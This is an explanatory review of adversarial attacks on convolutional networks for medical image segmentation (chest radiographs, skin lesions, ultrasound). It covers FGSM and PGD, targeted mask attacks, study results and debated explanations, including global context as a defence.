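# Adversarial attacks on convolutional biomedical image segmentation, and global context as a defence

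## What does a segmentation network do, and what is an adversarial perturbation?

Biomedical image segmentation divides a medical image into regions that matter to a clinician, such as an organ or a tumour and the tissue around it. Since the mid-2010s, the leading programs for this have been convolutional neural networks, which learn from images that people have outlined by hand. The network produces a segmentation mask, which labels each pixel as part of the organ or lesion, or as background. Computer-aided diagnosis and treatment planning use these masks.

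An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the image, often too faint for a person to notice, that makes the network draw the wrong outline. *Non-Local Context Encoder* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reported that the leading biomedical segmentation networks of the time were vulnerable to such attacks. It proposed a defence based on global context, meaning information from the whole image that the network uses to label each pixel.

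### Lungs and skin lesions

Lung segmentation is usually tested on a set of 247 chest radiographs from the Japanese Society of Radiological Technology (JSRT), 154 with a lung nodule and 93 without. According to *Improving the Segmentation of Anatomical Structures in Chest Radiographs using U-Net* (2018), each radiograph measures 2048 × 2048 pixels, with 12-bit grey levels (4,096 shades) and pixels 0.175 mm wide. A companion database, SCR, supplies masks for the lungs, heart and collarbones. Two observers and a consultant radiologist drew the masks, and the first observer's serve as the ground truth. He et al. shrank every image to 256 × 256 pixels, making each pixel about 1.4 mm wide, then trained on 124 of the radiographs and tested on the other 123.

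The lungs in JSRT are fairly easy to segment. *SCAN* (2017), a paper on segmenting the lungs and heart, notes that a nodule seldom alters the contour of the lung, so the masks mostly have normal shapes although most of the patients have nodules. *XLSor* (2019), another paper on lung segmentation, describes the abnormalities as mild and adds a harder test set of 100 more heavily diseased chests, which its team outlined from a different collection. A network can do well on JSRT largely by learning what a normal pair of lungs looks like, which favours a defence that relies on the regularity of the body.

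Skin lesions are less regular. The images are dermoscopic, which means they are magnified photographs taken with a technique that removes the reflection from the skin's surface and shows deeper layers. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) keeps a public archive of them and ran a competition at the 2016 International Symposium on Biomedical Imaging (ISBI), so the competition data is called ISBI 2016. *Skin Lesion Analysis toward Melanoma Detection* (Gutman, Codella and colleagues, 2016) describes 900 training and 379 test images, each with an expert's tracing of the lesion stored as a mask of 255 inside and 0 outside. ISIC repeated the competition with new data in 2017 and 2018, so "ISIC 2017" and "ISIC 2018" are separate datasets. *Skin Lesion Analysis Toward Melanoma Detection* (Codella, Gutman and colleagues, 2017) reports on the 2017 round, in which lesion segmentation was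 again one of three tasks.

### How a convolutional network labels a pixel

A convolutional layer computes each output value from a small window of its input. With a 3 × 3 window and a single input channel, it multiplies nine neighbouring values by nine learned weights and adds the products, then repeats this at the next position with the same weights. The result is a feature map, a grid of numbers that might indicate edges in one layer and larger patterns in a later one.

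The prediction at a given pixel can depend on only part of the image, called the pixel's receptive field. One 3 × 3 layer has a receptive field of 3 × 3 pixels, two have 5 × 5, and ten have 21 × 21. Extra layers add to the width, while subsampling, which passes the features on to a coarser grid, multiplies it. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured how much an output changes when each input pixel changes slightly. They found that the influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve, so the effective field is smaller than the nominal field calculated from the layers. In their analysis of a plain stack of n layers, the nominal field grows in proportion to n and the effective field only in proportion to √n. Their street-scene segmentation network had a nominal field of 505 × 505 pixels, but its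 effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 after it. A field of 505 pixels would cover the full width of a 256-pixel radiograph, but one of 150 would not.

Subsampling widens the view but blurs the position of a boundary. The best-known solution is *U-Net* (Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox, 2015), an encoder-decoder network designed for biomedical images. Its first half, the encoder, repeats a block of two 3 × 3 convolutions and a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each 2 × 2 square. Each block halves the resolution and doubles the number of feature channels. The decoder reverses this, doubling the resolution at each stage. Skip connections copy the encoder's feature maps to the decoder stage of matching resolution, so the final layers have both coarse features with a wide view and fine features with exact positions. A last layer turns the features at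 each pixel into a probability for each label.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, and in segmentation the loss is a sum over pixels:

L = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ)

Here p(yᵢ) is the probability that the network gives to the true label of pixel i. A pixel adds 0.01 to the loss if this probability is 0.99, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. Ronneberger and colleagues gave some pixels extra weight, such as those in the narrow gaps between touching cells, while He and colleagues used the plain sum for each predicted mask. To train the network, a computer works backwards through it to find the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as each network weight changes. Attackers carry the same calculation back one more step, to the input image, to find how fast the loss changes as each pixel changes.

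Several kinds of layer can add global context when a stack of convolutions captures too little. Pooling does this crudely by averaging features over large areas, up to the entire image, and passing the average to every position. Attention layers use the image to compute how much weight to give each feature. *XLSor* uses criss-cross attention, in which each position draws on features in its own row and column. Channel attention rescales whole feature channels by factors that depend on the full image. A non-local operation replaces the feature at each position with a weighted sum of the features at all positions. The potential benefit depends on what the image shows. He and colleagues note that the position of each lung helps to locate the other, while a skin image offers very little information of this kind.

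### Dice and Jaccard

Two overlap scores appear in nearly every experiment on these networks. Both are calculated from the numbers of true positives (TP, lesion pixels the network marks as lesion), false positives (FP, background pixels it marks as lesion) and false negatives (FN, lesion pixels it misses).

Dice = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Jaccard = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Suppose a lesion covers 1,000 pixels and the network marks 900, of which 800 are right. Then TP = 800, FP = 100 and FN = 200, so Dice is 1,600/1,900 = 0.84 and Jaccard is 800/1,100 = 0.73. In a 256 × 256 image, 99.5% of pixels would be labelled correctly, which is why plain accuracy is a poor measure for small objects. Neither Dice nor Jaccard counts background pixels that the network labels correctly.

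For a single image, the Jaccard index can be calculated from the Dice score, and vice versa, because Jaccard = Dice / (2 − Dice). This formula need not hold for averages over many images. Gutman and colleagues report that the best segmentation entry at ISBI 2016 reached a Dice score of 0.910 and a Jaccard index of 0.843, while the formula would give a Jaccard index of 0.835.

### Small changes, and how to measure them

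Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a hardly perceptible change to a photograph could make an image classifier name the wrong object. They searched for the change that most increased the network's error. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation. It is a small array of numbers δ, computed so that the network errs on x + δ although it handles the image x correctly. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) note in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that random noise causes far fewer errors than adversarial perturbations, even when the noise is much larger.

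A perturbation counts as small if its size is within the perturbation budget ε. Most experiments measure size with the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. With ε = 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the attacker may change every pixel by up to 8 grey levels. (Papers that scale pixel values to between 0 and 1 write this as 8/255, or about 0.03.) The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two norms can rank perturbations in opposite order. A change of 8 levels at all 65,536 pixels of a 256 × 256 greyscale image has an L-infinity size of 8 and an L2 size of 2,048, while a change of 200 levels at one pixel has a size of 200 in both norms.

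Kurakin and colleagues worked with everyday photographs and, in most of their experiments, kept to budgets of 16 or less on the 0–255 scale because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all. A radiologist may notice them more easily in a smooth grey radiograph, and He and colleagues used budgets of up to 32, an eighth of the full range. Bit depth also matters, since one level on the 0–255 scale corresponds to 16 of the 4,096 levels in an original JSRT file.

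Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they have the network, including its weights, and can compute its gradients. In a transfer attack, they compute the perturbation on a substitute network and use it on a target they cannot inspect. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that the same perturbation could fool a second network trained on different images. He and colleagues used white-box attacks, which are normally the harder test.

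### One step and many steps

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, needs a single gradient calculation:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here θ is the network's weights, y is the correct labels, and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The sign function reduces each entry of the gradient to its direction, +1 or −1. An L-infinity budget limits the change to each pixel separately, so if the loss were a linear function of the image, the attacker would do best to change every pixel by the full amount allowed.

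Projected gradient descent (PGD), also called iterative FGSM, takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

The operator Π is the projection. It moves any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the budget, and implementations also clip values to the valid range of 0 to 255. Here are both methods on four invented pixels, with ε = 8 and α = 1:

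| Original value | Gradient of the loss | Value after FGSM | Value after one PGD step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | +0.0031 | 128 | 121 |
| 64 | −0.0002 | 56 | 63 |
| 200 | +0.0450 | 208 | 201 |
| 3 | −0.0120 | 0 (clipped from −5) | 2 |

The second pixel hardly affects the loss, but FGSM moves it as far as the third, whose gradient is 225 times larger. PGD then computes a new gradient on the slightly altered image. The sign of the second pixel's gradient may well flip, which would return the pixel to 64. If the first pixel's gradient stays positive, that pixel reaches 128 after eight steps, and the projection keeps it there on the ninth. He et al. followed Kurakin et al. in using a step size of 1 and slightly more steps than a pixel needs to move by ε: 10 steps for ε = 8 and 36 for ε = 32.

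To test how reliably PGD finds the worst case, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. They found that the runs ended at very similar losses, and conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but they could not rule out rare, isolated perturbations that would. Their evidence came from classifiers of tiny images and depends on the gradients being informative. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack. PGD also generates the attacked images that a network learns from in adversarial training.

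### Thousands of labels at once

An attacker on a classifier has to change one label, whereas an attacker on a 256 × 256 segmentation has to target 65,536 labels with a single perturbation. Each input pixel lies in the receptive fields of many output pixels. Brightening it might help change some of their labels, while darkening it might help change others, so the summed gradient determines which way the attacker changes it.

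An attacker may accept any wrong label. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (2017) treats every pixel as a separate target, assigns each a random wrong class, and tries to get them all misclassified. Background pixels are targets too, although evaluations of everyday scenes often leave them out. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) calls it unrealistic to assume that an attacker would alter only non-background pixels, and trains its models with background as a separate class.

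Alternatively, the attacker can choose a mask and steer the network towards it. The plus sign in the update becomes a minus, because the attacker now lowers the loss measured against the chosen mask. He and colleagues chose the inverse of the true mask, with lung as background and background as lung. A fully successful attack would bring Dice to 0.

With only two labels, making every pixel wrong is the same as inverting the mask, but the losses used for these two goals weight pixels differently. Let p be the probability of the true label at some pixel. If the attacker raises the ordinary loss, −log p, that pixel's score contributes to the gradient in proportion to 1 − p. If the attacker lowers the loss for the opposite label, −log(1 − p), the contribution is proportional to p. For a pixel labelled correctly with 99% confidence, these factors are 0.01 and 0.99. The ordinary loss therefore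 concentrates on pixels that are already wrong, where raising it further adds no errors. *SegPGD* (2022), an attack made for segmentation, splits the loss into separate terms for correct and wrong pixels so that it can weight them differently.

An inverted lung mask would look obviously wrong to any radiologist, but the attacker can just as well supply a plausible mask, such as a lung outline with one corner missing. Such an error barely lowers the overlap scores. A mask that omits 5% of the lung and is otherwise perfect still has a Dice score of 0.97.

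## How badly do small perturbations damage these models, and why?

An attacker with access to the gradients of an ordinary medical segmentation network can ruin its output by changing each pixel by two or three grey levels out of 255. Without the gradients, the attacker needs larger changes. Researchers showed both results between 2018 and 2021, and tests on newer networks broadly agree. The reasons for this sensitivity are less settled. He et al. attribute much of it to the short range of convolutions, so they propose global context as the remedy. At least four other explanations exist, and one suggests that taking in more of the image could make the networks more sensitive.

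### Attacks on brain scans, skin lesions and chest radiographs

Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, attacked networks for two medical tasks. The first was classifying skin lesions into ten classes, using 1,300 dermoscopic images, half of them for training. The second was segmenting brain structures on MRI scans, using 27 volumes split 80–20 between training and testing.

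For segmentation they used Dense Adversary Generation, the attack from *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* that treats each pixel as a separate target. They tried three kinds of false mask. One labelled everything as background, one gave a random wrong class to a small share of the pixels, and one enlarged a single structure. They computed the perturbations on separately trained networks, so these were transfer attacks. The table gives Dice scores, with the last column averaged over all the attacks:

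| Network | Clean images | Random noise | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegNet | 0.842 | 0.595 | 0.470 |
| U-Net | 0.862 | 0.759 | 0.453 |
| DenseNet | 0.861 | 0.848 | 0.667 |

The random noise is a control. Paschali and colleagues matched it to the attacks on structural similarity, a score for how alike two images look, so that both kinds of altered image were equally close to the original. U-Net lost 0.10 to the noise and 0.41 to the attacks, which is good evidence that the direction of the change matters more than its size. SegNet is a weaker case, because noise alone did two-thirds of the damage. (The paper lists U-Net's loss as a 40.92% drop, but this is the difference in Dice points. As a share of the clean score, U-Net lost 47%.)

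The damage depended heavily on the false mask the attacker chose. SegNet's score fell to about 0.3 when the target was an all-background mask, but stayed near 0.7 when the target only enlarged one structure. Some of that gap comes from the scoring, since a mask with one enlarged structure is still mostly correct.

The skin classifiers also lost accuracy under attack, and their accuracy on clean images was a poor predictor of how much they lost. Inception V4 and MobileNet scored 0.81 and 0.80 on clean images. Under FGSM, Inception V4 fell to between 0.41 and 0.45, depending on the network used to compute the attack, and MobileNet fell to between 0.21 and 0.34. Inception V3 was the least accurate on clean images, at 0.71, but the most accurate under FGSM, at 0.45 to 0.57.

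Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Impact of Adversarial Examples on Deep Learning Models for Biomedical Image Segmentation*, showed that an attacker can control the whole predicted mask. They trained one U-Net on skin lesions from ISBI 2016 and another on the optic disc, the spot on the retina where the optic nerve leaves the eye. For each attacked image, they used another image's true mask as the target, which guaranteed a medically plausible shape.

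Their attack takes its gradient only from pixels that do not yet match the target, and takes larger steps as the match improves. Over 1,000 attacked images, the average Jaccard index between the predicted and target masks was 0.89 for skin and 0.97 for the optic disc. When the attack used the gradient from every pixel instead, the averages were only 0.43 and 0.47. A weak attack can make a network look much safer than it is, which is a recurring problem in the literature.

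Ozbulak and colleagues describe the perturbations as mostly invisible, which is fair for the image as a whole but not for every pixel. In skin images, the most-changed pixel moved by an average of 0.16 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 41 grey levels, which is more than the largest change He and colleagues allowed. The perturbation's L2 size was only 3.88 on the same scale, whereas changing every pixel of a 256 × 256 greyscale image by 8 levels would give 8.0. The attack minimises the L2 size, so it can change a few pixels a lot and the rest hardly at all.

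In *Adversarial Heart Attack*, Bortsova, Dubost and colleagues (2021) trained a variant of U-Net to label the lungs, collarbones and heart on JSRT radiographs shrunk to 512 × 512 pixels. They used 100 images for training and 20 for the attacks. They then ran PGD for 100 steps to make the model outline the heart as a playing-card heart symbol, a shape no patient's heart could have, while keeping its outlines of the other organs unchanged. They tried both a small and a large symbol.

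They also tried attacks without access to the target network, computing the perturbation on a second network with the same architecture. The figures below are Jaccard indices, with budgets converted to grey levels out of 255:

| Budget | White-box: overlap with small symbol | White-box: overlap with large symbol | Transfer, any wrong mask: overlap with true masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.880 | 0.667 | 0.874 |
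| 2.6 | 0.969 | 0.832 | 0.842 |
| 5.1 | 0.978 | 0.952 | 0.747 |
| 10.2 | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.455 |
| 20.4 | 0.986 | 0.991 | 0.127 |

On clean images, the network's heart masks overlapped the true hearts with a Jaccard index of 0.873. At a budget of about 5 levels, its masks therefore matched the attacker's target mask more closely than they had matched the true hearts on clean images. White-box attacks that aimed for any wrong mask were just as effective, reducing the overlap with the true masks from 0.90 to almost zero at 2.6 levels.

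The transfer attacks did not produce a heart symbol at any budget, even though the two networks shared 77 of their 100 training images. The attacks could still degrade the masks, but only with larger perturbations (last column). Bortsova and colleagues conclude that the risk of manipulated masks is limited when attackers cannot know the weights.

This seems to conflict with the brain scan results, where transfer attacks cut U-Net's Dice score nearly in half. The size of the perturbations probably explains most of the difference. Paschali and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.002 to 0.004 between original and attacked scans. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as in their definition of the attack, that is a typical change of 11 to 16 grey levels per pixel. Transfer attacks in that range also did severe damage on the chest radiographs.

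### The claim to have been first

Paschali and colleagues showed that three segmentation networks were sensitive to adversarial perturbations a year before He and colleagues attacked five, including U-Net, which both groups tested. He and colleagues write that theirs is the first paper to discover this sensitivity in all the leading convolutional networks for biomedical segmentation, but they were not the first to discover the weakness itself. Paschali and colleagues had also claimed priority, for medical imaging in general.

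He and colleagues ran white-box attacks on five published networks, using lung and skin images and 18 perturbation budgets from 0.5 to 32. They compared more segmentation networks and more budgets than any other early study, although their results do not cover all segmentation networks. They also used masks with only two labels, a few months before Ozbulak and colleagues claimed to be the first to study such medical segmentation masks.

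### Results from 2025 and 2026

Budathoki and Dhakal (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation*, tested CLIPSeg, a network that segments whatever a text prompt describes and whose encoders are transformers rather than convolutional networks. They adapted it to three kinds of medical image and attacked it with FGSM and with 40 steps of PGD. The Dice scores, with budgets on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, were:

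| Images | Clean | FGSM, 0.01 | PGD, 0.01 | FGSM, 0.03 | PGD, 0.03 | FGSM, 0.1 | PGD, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (ISBI 2016) | 0.923 | 0.844 | 0.893 | 0.802 | 0.904 | 0.758 | 0.832 |
| Bowel polyps | 0.888 | 0.751 | 0.713 | 0.676 | 0.792 | 0.584 | 0.478 |
| Heart ultrasound | 0.899 | 0.760 | 0.466 | 0.733 | 0.342 | 0.711 | 0.152 |

The ultrasound scores collapse. The skin scores look reassuring, but those under PGD are weak evidence of the network's robustness. On skin, PGD did less damage at a budget of 0.03 than at 0.01, and less than one-step FGSM at every budget. A competent attack should never do less damage with a larger budget, because the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does. A badly chosen step size could produce this pattern. The FGSM scores show only that the true worst case is at least that bad.

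Budathoki and Dhakal suggest that greyscale images are more vulnerable because an attack on one colour channel leaves the other two intact. This explanation is hard to accept because FGSM and PGD change all three channels at once, and the datasets differ in much more than colour.

In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (June 2026) attacked a U-Net that detects cylinders of known size and contrast in scans of a phantom, the plastic block that holds them. The network stands in for human readers when physicists look for the lowest radiation dose that still gives usable images. Its encoder scores confidence that a cylinder is present from 0 to 3, and its decoder produces a heat map of the cylinder's position rather than a segmentation mask.

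FGSM changed the confidence score in up to 75% of images, using perturbation budgets between 0.002 and 0.05 on the normalised pixel scale. If that scale runs from 0 to 1, these budgets allow changes of about half a grey level to 13 grey levels. Position was harder to shift, with success rates of about 25% for small perturbations and 42% for moderate ones. Balli and colleagues attribute this difference to U-Net's spatial structure, but they did not test other architectures.

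They also used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest L2 change that alters the prediction. It succeeded on 52% of images for the score and 55% for the position. The 52% figure is probably too low, because FGSM had already changed the score in up to three-quarters of the images. Damaging perturbations therefore existed for many images where the more elaborate search failed to find them.

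Dietrich and McShannon (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, gave the attacker much less information. The attacker could not see the network's weights or gradients and had no substitute network, but could submit 500 altered versions of an image and see the resulting masks. The target was a U-Net that outlines thyroid nodules, tested on 31 nodules.

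One attack amplified speckle, the grainy texture of ultrasound, near the edge of the predicted nodule, and reduced the average Dice score from 0.76 to 0.47. Another scrambled part of the image's frequency content and reduced the score to 0.65. A generic attack that altered single pixels reduced it only to 0.75. The first attack was stronger than a realistic one would be, because it used the true mask to choose the best altered image and because its largest change to a pixel averaged 0.27 on a scale of 0 to 1, or 69 grey levels. That change is much larger than most white-box studies allow, although the attacked images still looked similar to the originals because real speckle varies so much.

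Classifiers of skin and chest images also remain fragile. In *CAMEO* (2026), a study of skin-condition diagnosis, the model that was most accurate on clean images fell from 0.848 to 0.085 under FGSM with a budget of 0.01 in normalised units, which do not convert directly to grey levels. A less accurate model still scored 0.272. Similarly, in 2018 the least accurate skin classifier was the most robust.

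### Near-linear behaviour in many dimensions

*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) refers to "several speculations" about why adversarial examples exist. That description is still reasonable, because very few experiments on medical images change one suspected cause while holding everything else fixed.

In the best-developed explanation, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, and that a linear function of many inputs is enough to produce sensitivity to small perturbations. Earlier writers had suspected that the networks were too non-linear or had overfitted their training data.

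Suppose that the network's score for one pixel is a plain weighted sum of its inputs, and that the network labels the pixel as lung when the score is above zero. A perturbation δ shifts the score by Σᵢ wᵢδᵢ. As in FGSM, the attacker moves every input by the full budget ε, in the direction of its weight's sign. All the terms are then positive, and the shift is

ε · Σᵢ |wᵢ| = ε · m · n

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. The budget stays the same however many inputs there are, but the shift grows in proportion to n.

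Take 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of size 0.01, and a change of 2/255 (two grey levels, or 0.0078) to each:

- With the signs aligned, the shift is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.0078 = 0.78.
- With random signs, most of the terms cancel. The typical size of the sum grows only with the square root of n, so the shift is about 100 × 0.01 × 0.0078 = 0.008.

The two perturbations are the same size in the L-infinity and L2 norms, but the aligned one has 100 times the effect of the random one. If the network converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function, the aligned change lowers a pixel's probability of being lung from 60% to 41%, which flips its label. The random change lowers it only to about 59.8%. If the perturbation is 8 grey levels instead of 2, the aligned change shifts the score by 3.1, enough to flip even a pixel at 95%.

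Real linear models behave like this. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which is linear apart from the final conversion to a probability, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM with a budget of 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. That is a large budget, but the digits are nearly pure black and white and people can still read them. The problem can therefore occur without depth or strong non-linearity.

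The evidence for deep networks is less direct. FGSM treats the loss as linear, and it works well on them. With a budget of 0.1, it made a convolutional network misclassify 87% of small colour photographs. The theory also explains why random noise does so much less harm, as the control on the brain scans showed for U-Net and DenseNet. And it fits the weakness of the single-pixel attack on thyroid images. Dietrich and McShannon report an average L2 size of 0.29 for that attack. With steps of 0.05, that is roughly 34 changed pixels out of 65,536, too few for small effects to add up to much.

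Bortsova and colleagues could not produce their heart symbols on radiographs with FGSM, but succeeded with 100 small steps of PGD. The failure of FGSM is compatible with strong curvature in the network, which would make the gradient change between steps, but does not prove it. Several steps would help even if every score were perfectly linear, because a targeted attack on a mask has to produce the target label at thousands of pixels with one perturbation, and the best compromise shifts as some pixels change label.

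### A loss that treats pixels independently

The usual pixel-by-pixel loss does not reward a mask for forming a coherent shape, so the network may learn to judge each pixel largely independently of the others. He and colleagues point to this independence when they introduce the threat, and an attacker might exploit it.

The obvious test is to train with a different loss, and several researchers have done so for other reasons. Bortsova and colleagues trained their network to maximise the Jaccard index, which depends on the whole mask at once. Under a perturbation of 2.6 grey levels, that network lost nearly all its overlap with the true masks. CDNN, which He and colleagues attacked, also has a loss based on the Jaccard index and failed on both lungs and skin. The thyroid network, CLIPSeg and the three brain networks were trained on a mixture of pixel-wise and Dice losses, and they were all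 vulnerable too.

Replacing the pixel-wise loss with an overlap score clearly does not make these models robust. This doesn't show that the loss is irrelevant, because none of these studies trained one architecture with both losses and compared the results. Overlap scores also differ only slightly from treating pixels independently, since a false positive is penalised equally whether it extends the edge of a lung or sits alone in the corner of the image.

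Bortsova and colleagues found that the attack with heart symbols overrode the shape of the heart with no apparent difficulty, and inferred that the network had never really learned that shape. This suggests that a loss penalising impossible anatomy might do better.

### Small training sets

Expert-drawn masks are expensive, and medical training sets are small. He et al. argue that networks trained on so few images overfit, which makes them more sensitive to noise and therefore to attacks. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, a study of malaria microscopy, summarises similar arguments from earlier work, along with the idea that medical scans are vulnerable because they are highly standardised and have similar backgrounds.

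He and colleagues assert that small datasets make networks vulnerable to attack, but they don't test this, and their own experiments fit poorly with it. InvertedNet has fewer parameters than U-Net to reduce overfitting, yet its lung masks under attack were as bad as the others. Their own network was trained on the same 124 radiographs, without augmentation, and they report that attacks barely reduced its performance. If that result is sound, a small training set cannot be enough to make a network fragile.

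Networks trained on large datasets are also vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues fooled GoogLeNet, which was trained on more than a million photographs, with a change of about one grey level. They also note that standard remedies for overfitting, such as dropout and averaging several models, did not make networks much less vulnerable. *Robust SAM* (2025) reports that adversarial examples significantly degrade the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large segmentation network pretrained for general use. Balli and colleagues trained their CT network on four-fifths of 30,000 images in each run, but all the images came from one phantom, so they were far less varied than a dataset of that size would usually be.

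A small dataset may still make the damage somewhat worse. Testing this would require training the same network on, say, 50, 100 and 200 radiographs and attacking each version equally hard, which none of these studies did.

### Reliance on high-frequency detail

An image's frequency content describes how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next. Smooth shading is low-frequency, while grain, fine texture and sharp edges are high-frequency. A perturbation of a few grey levels can alter the fine texture considerably without changing the broad shapes. If a network relies on texture that people ignore, an attacker can change the network's output without changing what people see.

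Balli and colleagues looked for such an effect by comparing 93 numerical features of the CT images before and after attack. Overall brightness statistics hardly changed. The features that separated successful attacks from failed ones were mostly measures of texture. Cluster shade, which reflects how lopsided the relations between neighbouring grey levels are, rose by about 35% in successful FGSM attacks on the confidence score and by 20% in successful Carlini–Wagner attacks. It barely changed in attacks on the position. These correlations do not establish that the network relies on texture, because scattering small changes over an image disturbs its texture whatever the network relies on. However, that does not explain why successful and failed attacks differed.

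Pictures of the perturbation itself are less convincing evidence. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) magnified the perturbations on chest radiographs ten times, saw structured noise in anatomically informative regions, and concluded that the attack disrupts the texture the classifier uses to recognise COVID-19. But *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* summarises work by Ma and colleagues in which the perturbations tended to fall outside the diseased areas. In the attacks on the heart, the noise was not concentrated around the heart either, even when the attacker cared only about the heart's label. Bortsova and colleagues attribute this to the attack's loss, which kept lowering the heart's probability at background pixels across the image, even though those pixels already had the right label. A map of the noise may therefore show where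 the loss was easy to change, which is not necessarily the part of the image the network relies on.

The skin study, *CAMEO*, comes closer to testing its explanation experimentally. It attributes the brittleness of its most accurate model to a reliance on high-frequency features of the background. Training with images that kept the lesion but varied the skin around it improved accuracy under attack at every budget up to 0.05. This supports the claim that the model relies on the background, but it doesn't single out high frequencies, since changing the skin tone alters the low frequencies at least as much.

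Evidence also suggests that fine detail is only part of the problem. Dietrich and McShannon's frequency attack altered a middle band, between the broad shading and the finest grain, and reduced the Dice score by 0.11. When they blurred the images attacked with speckle and applied a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, the score rose only from 0.47 to 0.57. Such filtering removes much of the fine grain, so much of the damage must have come from elsewhere. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) describes an attack that, instead of adding pixel noise, adjusts the text input of an image generator until the generated radiograph fools a classifier. It reports failures on images that look clinically plausible.

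If high frequencies were the main cause, removing or rebuilding them should be a strong defence. *Layer-wise Noise Guided Selective Wavelet Reconstruction for Robust Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) tries this kind of defence with wavelets, which split an image into coarse and fine components.

### Narrow receptive fields

A network that labels a pixel from a small neighbourhood can use only the evidence there, which the attacker has altered. The non-local context encoder also draws on distant parts of the image, and He and colleagues argue that the attacker would then have to disturb those parts too. In their example, an attack on the left lung would need a matching attack on the right one. They expect a successful attack to require a larger perturbation as a result.

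Some of the evidence cited for this idea supports a weaker claim. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* describes research on single-pixel attacks against models that classify small everyday photographs. Pixels near a sensitive one tended to be sensitive too, so the researcher attributed the vulnerability to receptive fields rather than individual pixels or neurons. This suggests that vulnerability spreads through a convolutional network's receptive fields, but the research does not compare narrow receptive fields with wide ones.

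The radiographs offer better support. Bortsova and colleagues tried to make organs smaller or larger in the network's segmentation, with a budget of about 5 grey levels, and some of the attacks partly failed. When they shrank a collarbone, the network often extended the neighbouring lung into the gap, although the attack's target there was background. The network had apparently learned that the two belong next to each other, and the attack did not override this. A network that had learned more such relations, over longer distances, might be harder to fool.

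Other attacks in the same experiment failed because a change of 5 levels cannot disguise regions that are much darker or brighter than lung. The attacks could not extend the lung segmentation into the air at the corners of the image or into the area around the neck, and with a target 1.8 times the normal size, the overlap was only 0.78 for the left lung and 0.83 for the right. This simpler explanation does not require the model to have learned any anatomy.

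The comparison of published networks gives mixed results. He et al. call the lung masks of four attacked networks "appalling" at a perturbation budget of 32. SLSDeep, which pools features over large regions, is not among the four. NWCN is, although it is also designed to capture context, using convolution windows whose sampling points are spread apart to cover a larger area. Both networks failed on skin images. The networks differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of the receptive field. Paschali et al. have a similar problem when they credit skip connections for DenseNet's robustness. U-Net also has skip connections, but under attack it scored slightly below SegNet, which they describe as having none.

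The linear account implies that global context makes a network more vulnerable, which is the opposite of the narrow-field view, because a wider receptive field lets the attacker change more of the inputs that affect each output. With the same weights of 0.01 and change of two grey levels, a receptive field of 21 × 21 pixels has 441 inputs, and the largest possible shift is 0.035. A field that covers a whole 256 × 256 image has 65,536 inputs, and the largest possible shift is 5.1, about 150 times as large.

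The comparison assumes that the weights stay at 0.01 as inputs are added, but training need not keep them there. If the network takes a plain average, each of n inputs has a weight of 1/n, so the weights always sum to 1 and the largest shift equals the budget for both fields. A wider field makes the output easier to shift if the added inputs increase the total weight. It could make the output harder to shift if they take weight away from inputs that are easier to manipulate, or if the attacker cannot push them all in a useful direction at once because they also affect other pixels.

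An experiment by Bortsova and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate the two accounts. Their network had a receptive field of 184 × 184 pixels, about a third of the width of the image. When they confined the noise to the pixels that could influence the heart's labels, the heart symbol still appeared. When they confined it to a tight box around the heart itself, the attack failed. The untouched surroundings may have helped the network predict the correct labels, which would fit the narrow-field account. Alternatively, the attack may have relied on altering those surroundings as extra inputs.

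## What could such an attack do in clinical use?

The harm from a wrong mask depends on what a hospital uses the mask for, and on whether anyone looks at it before acting.

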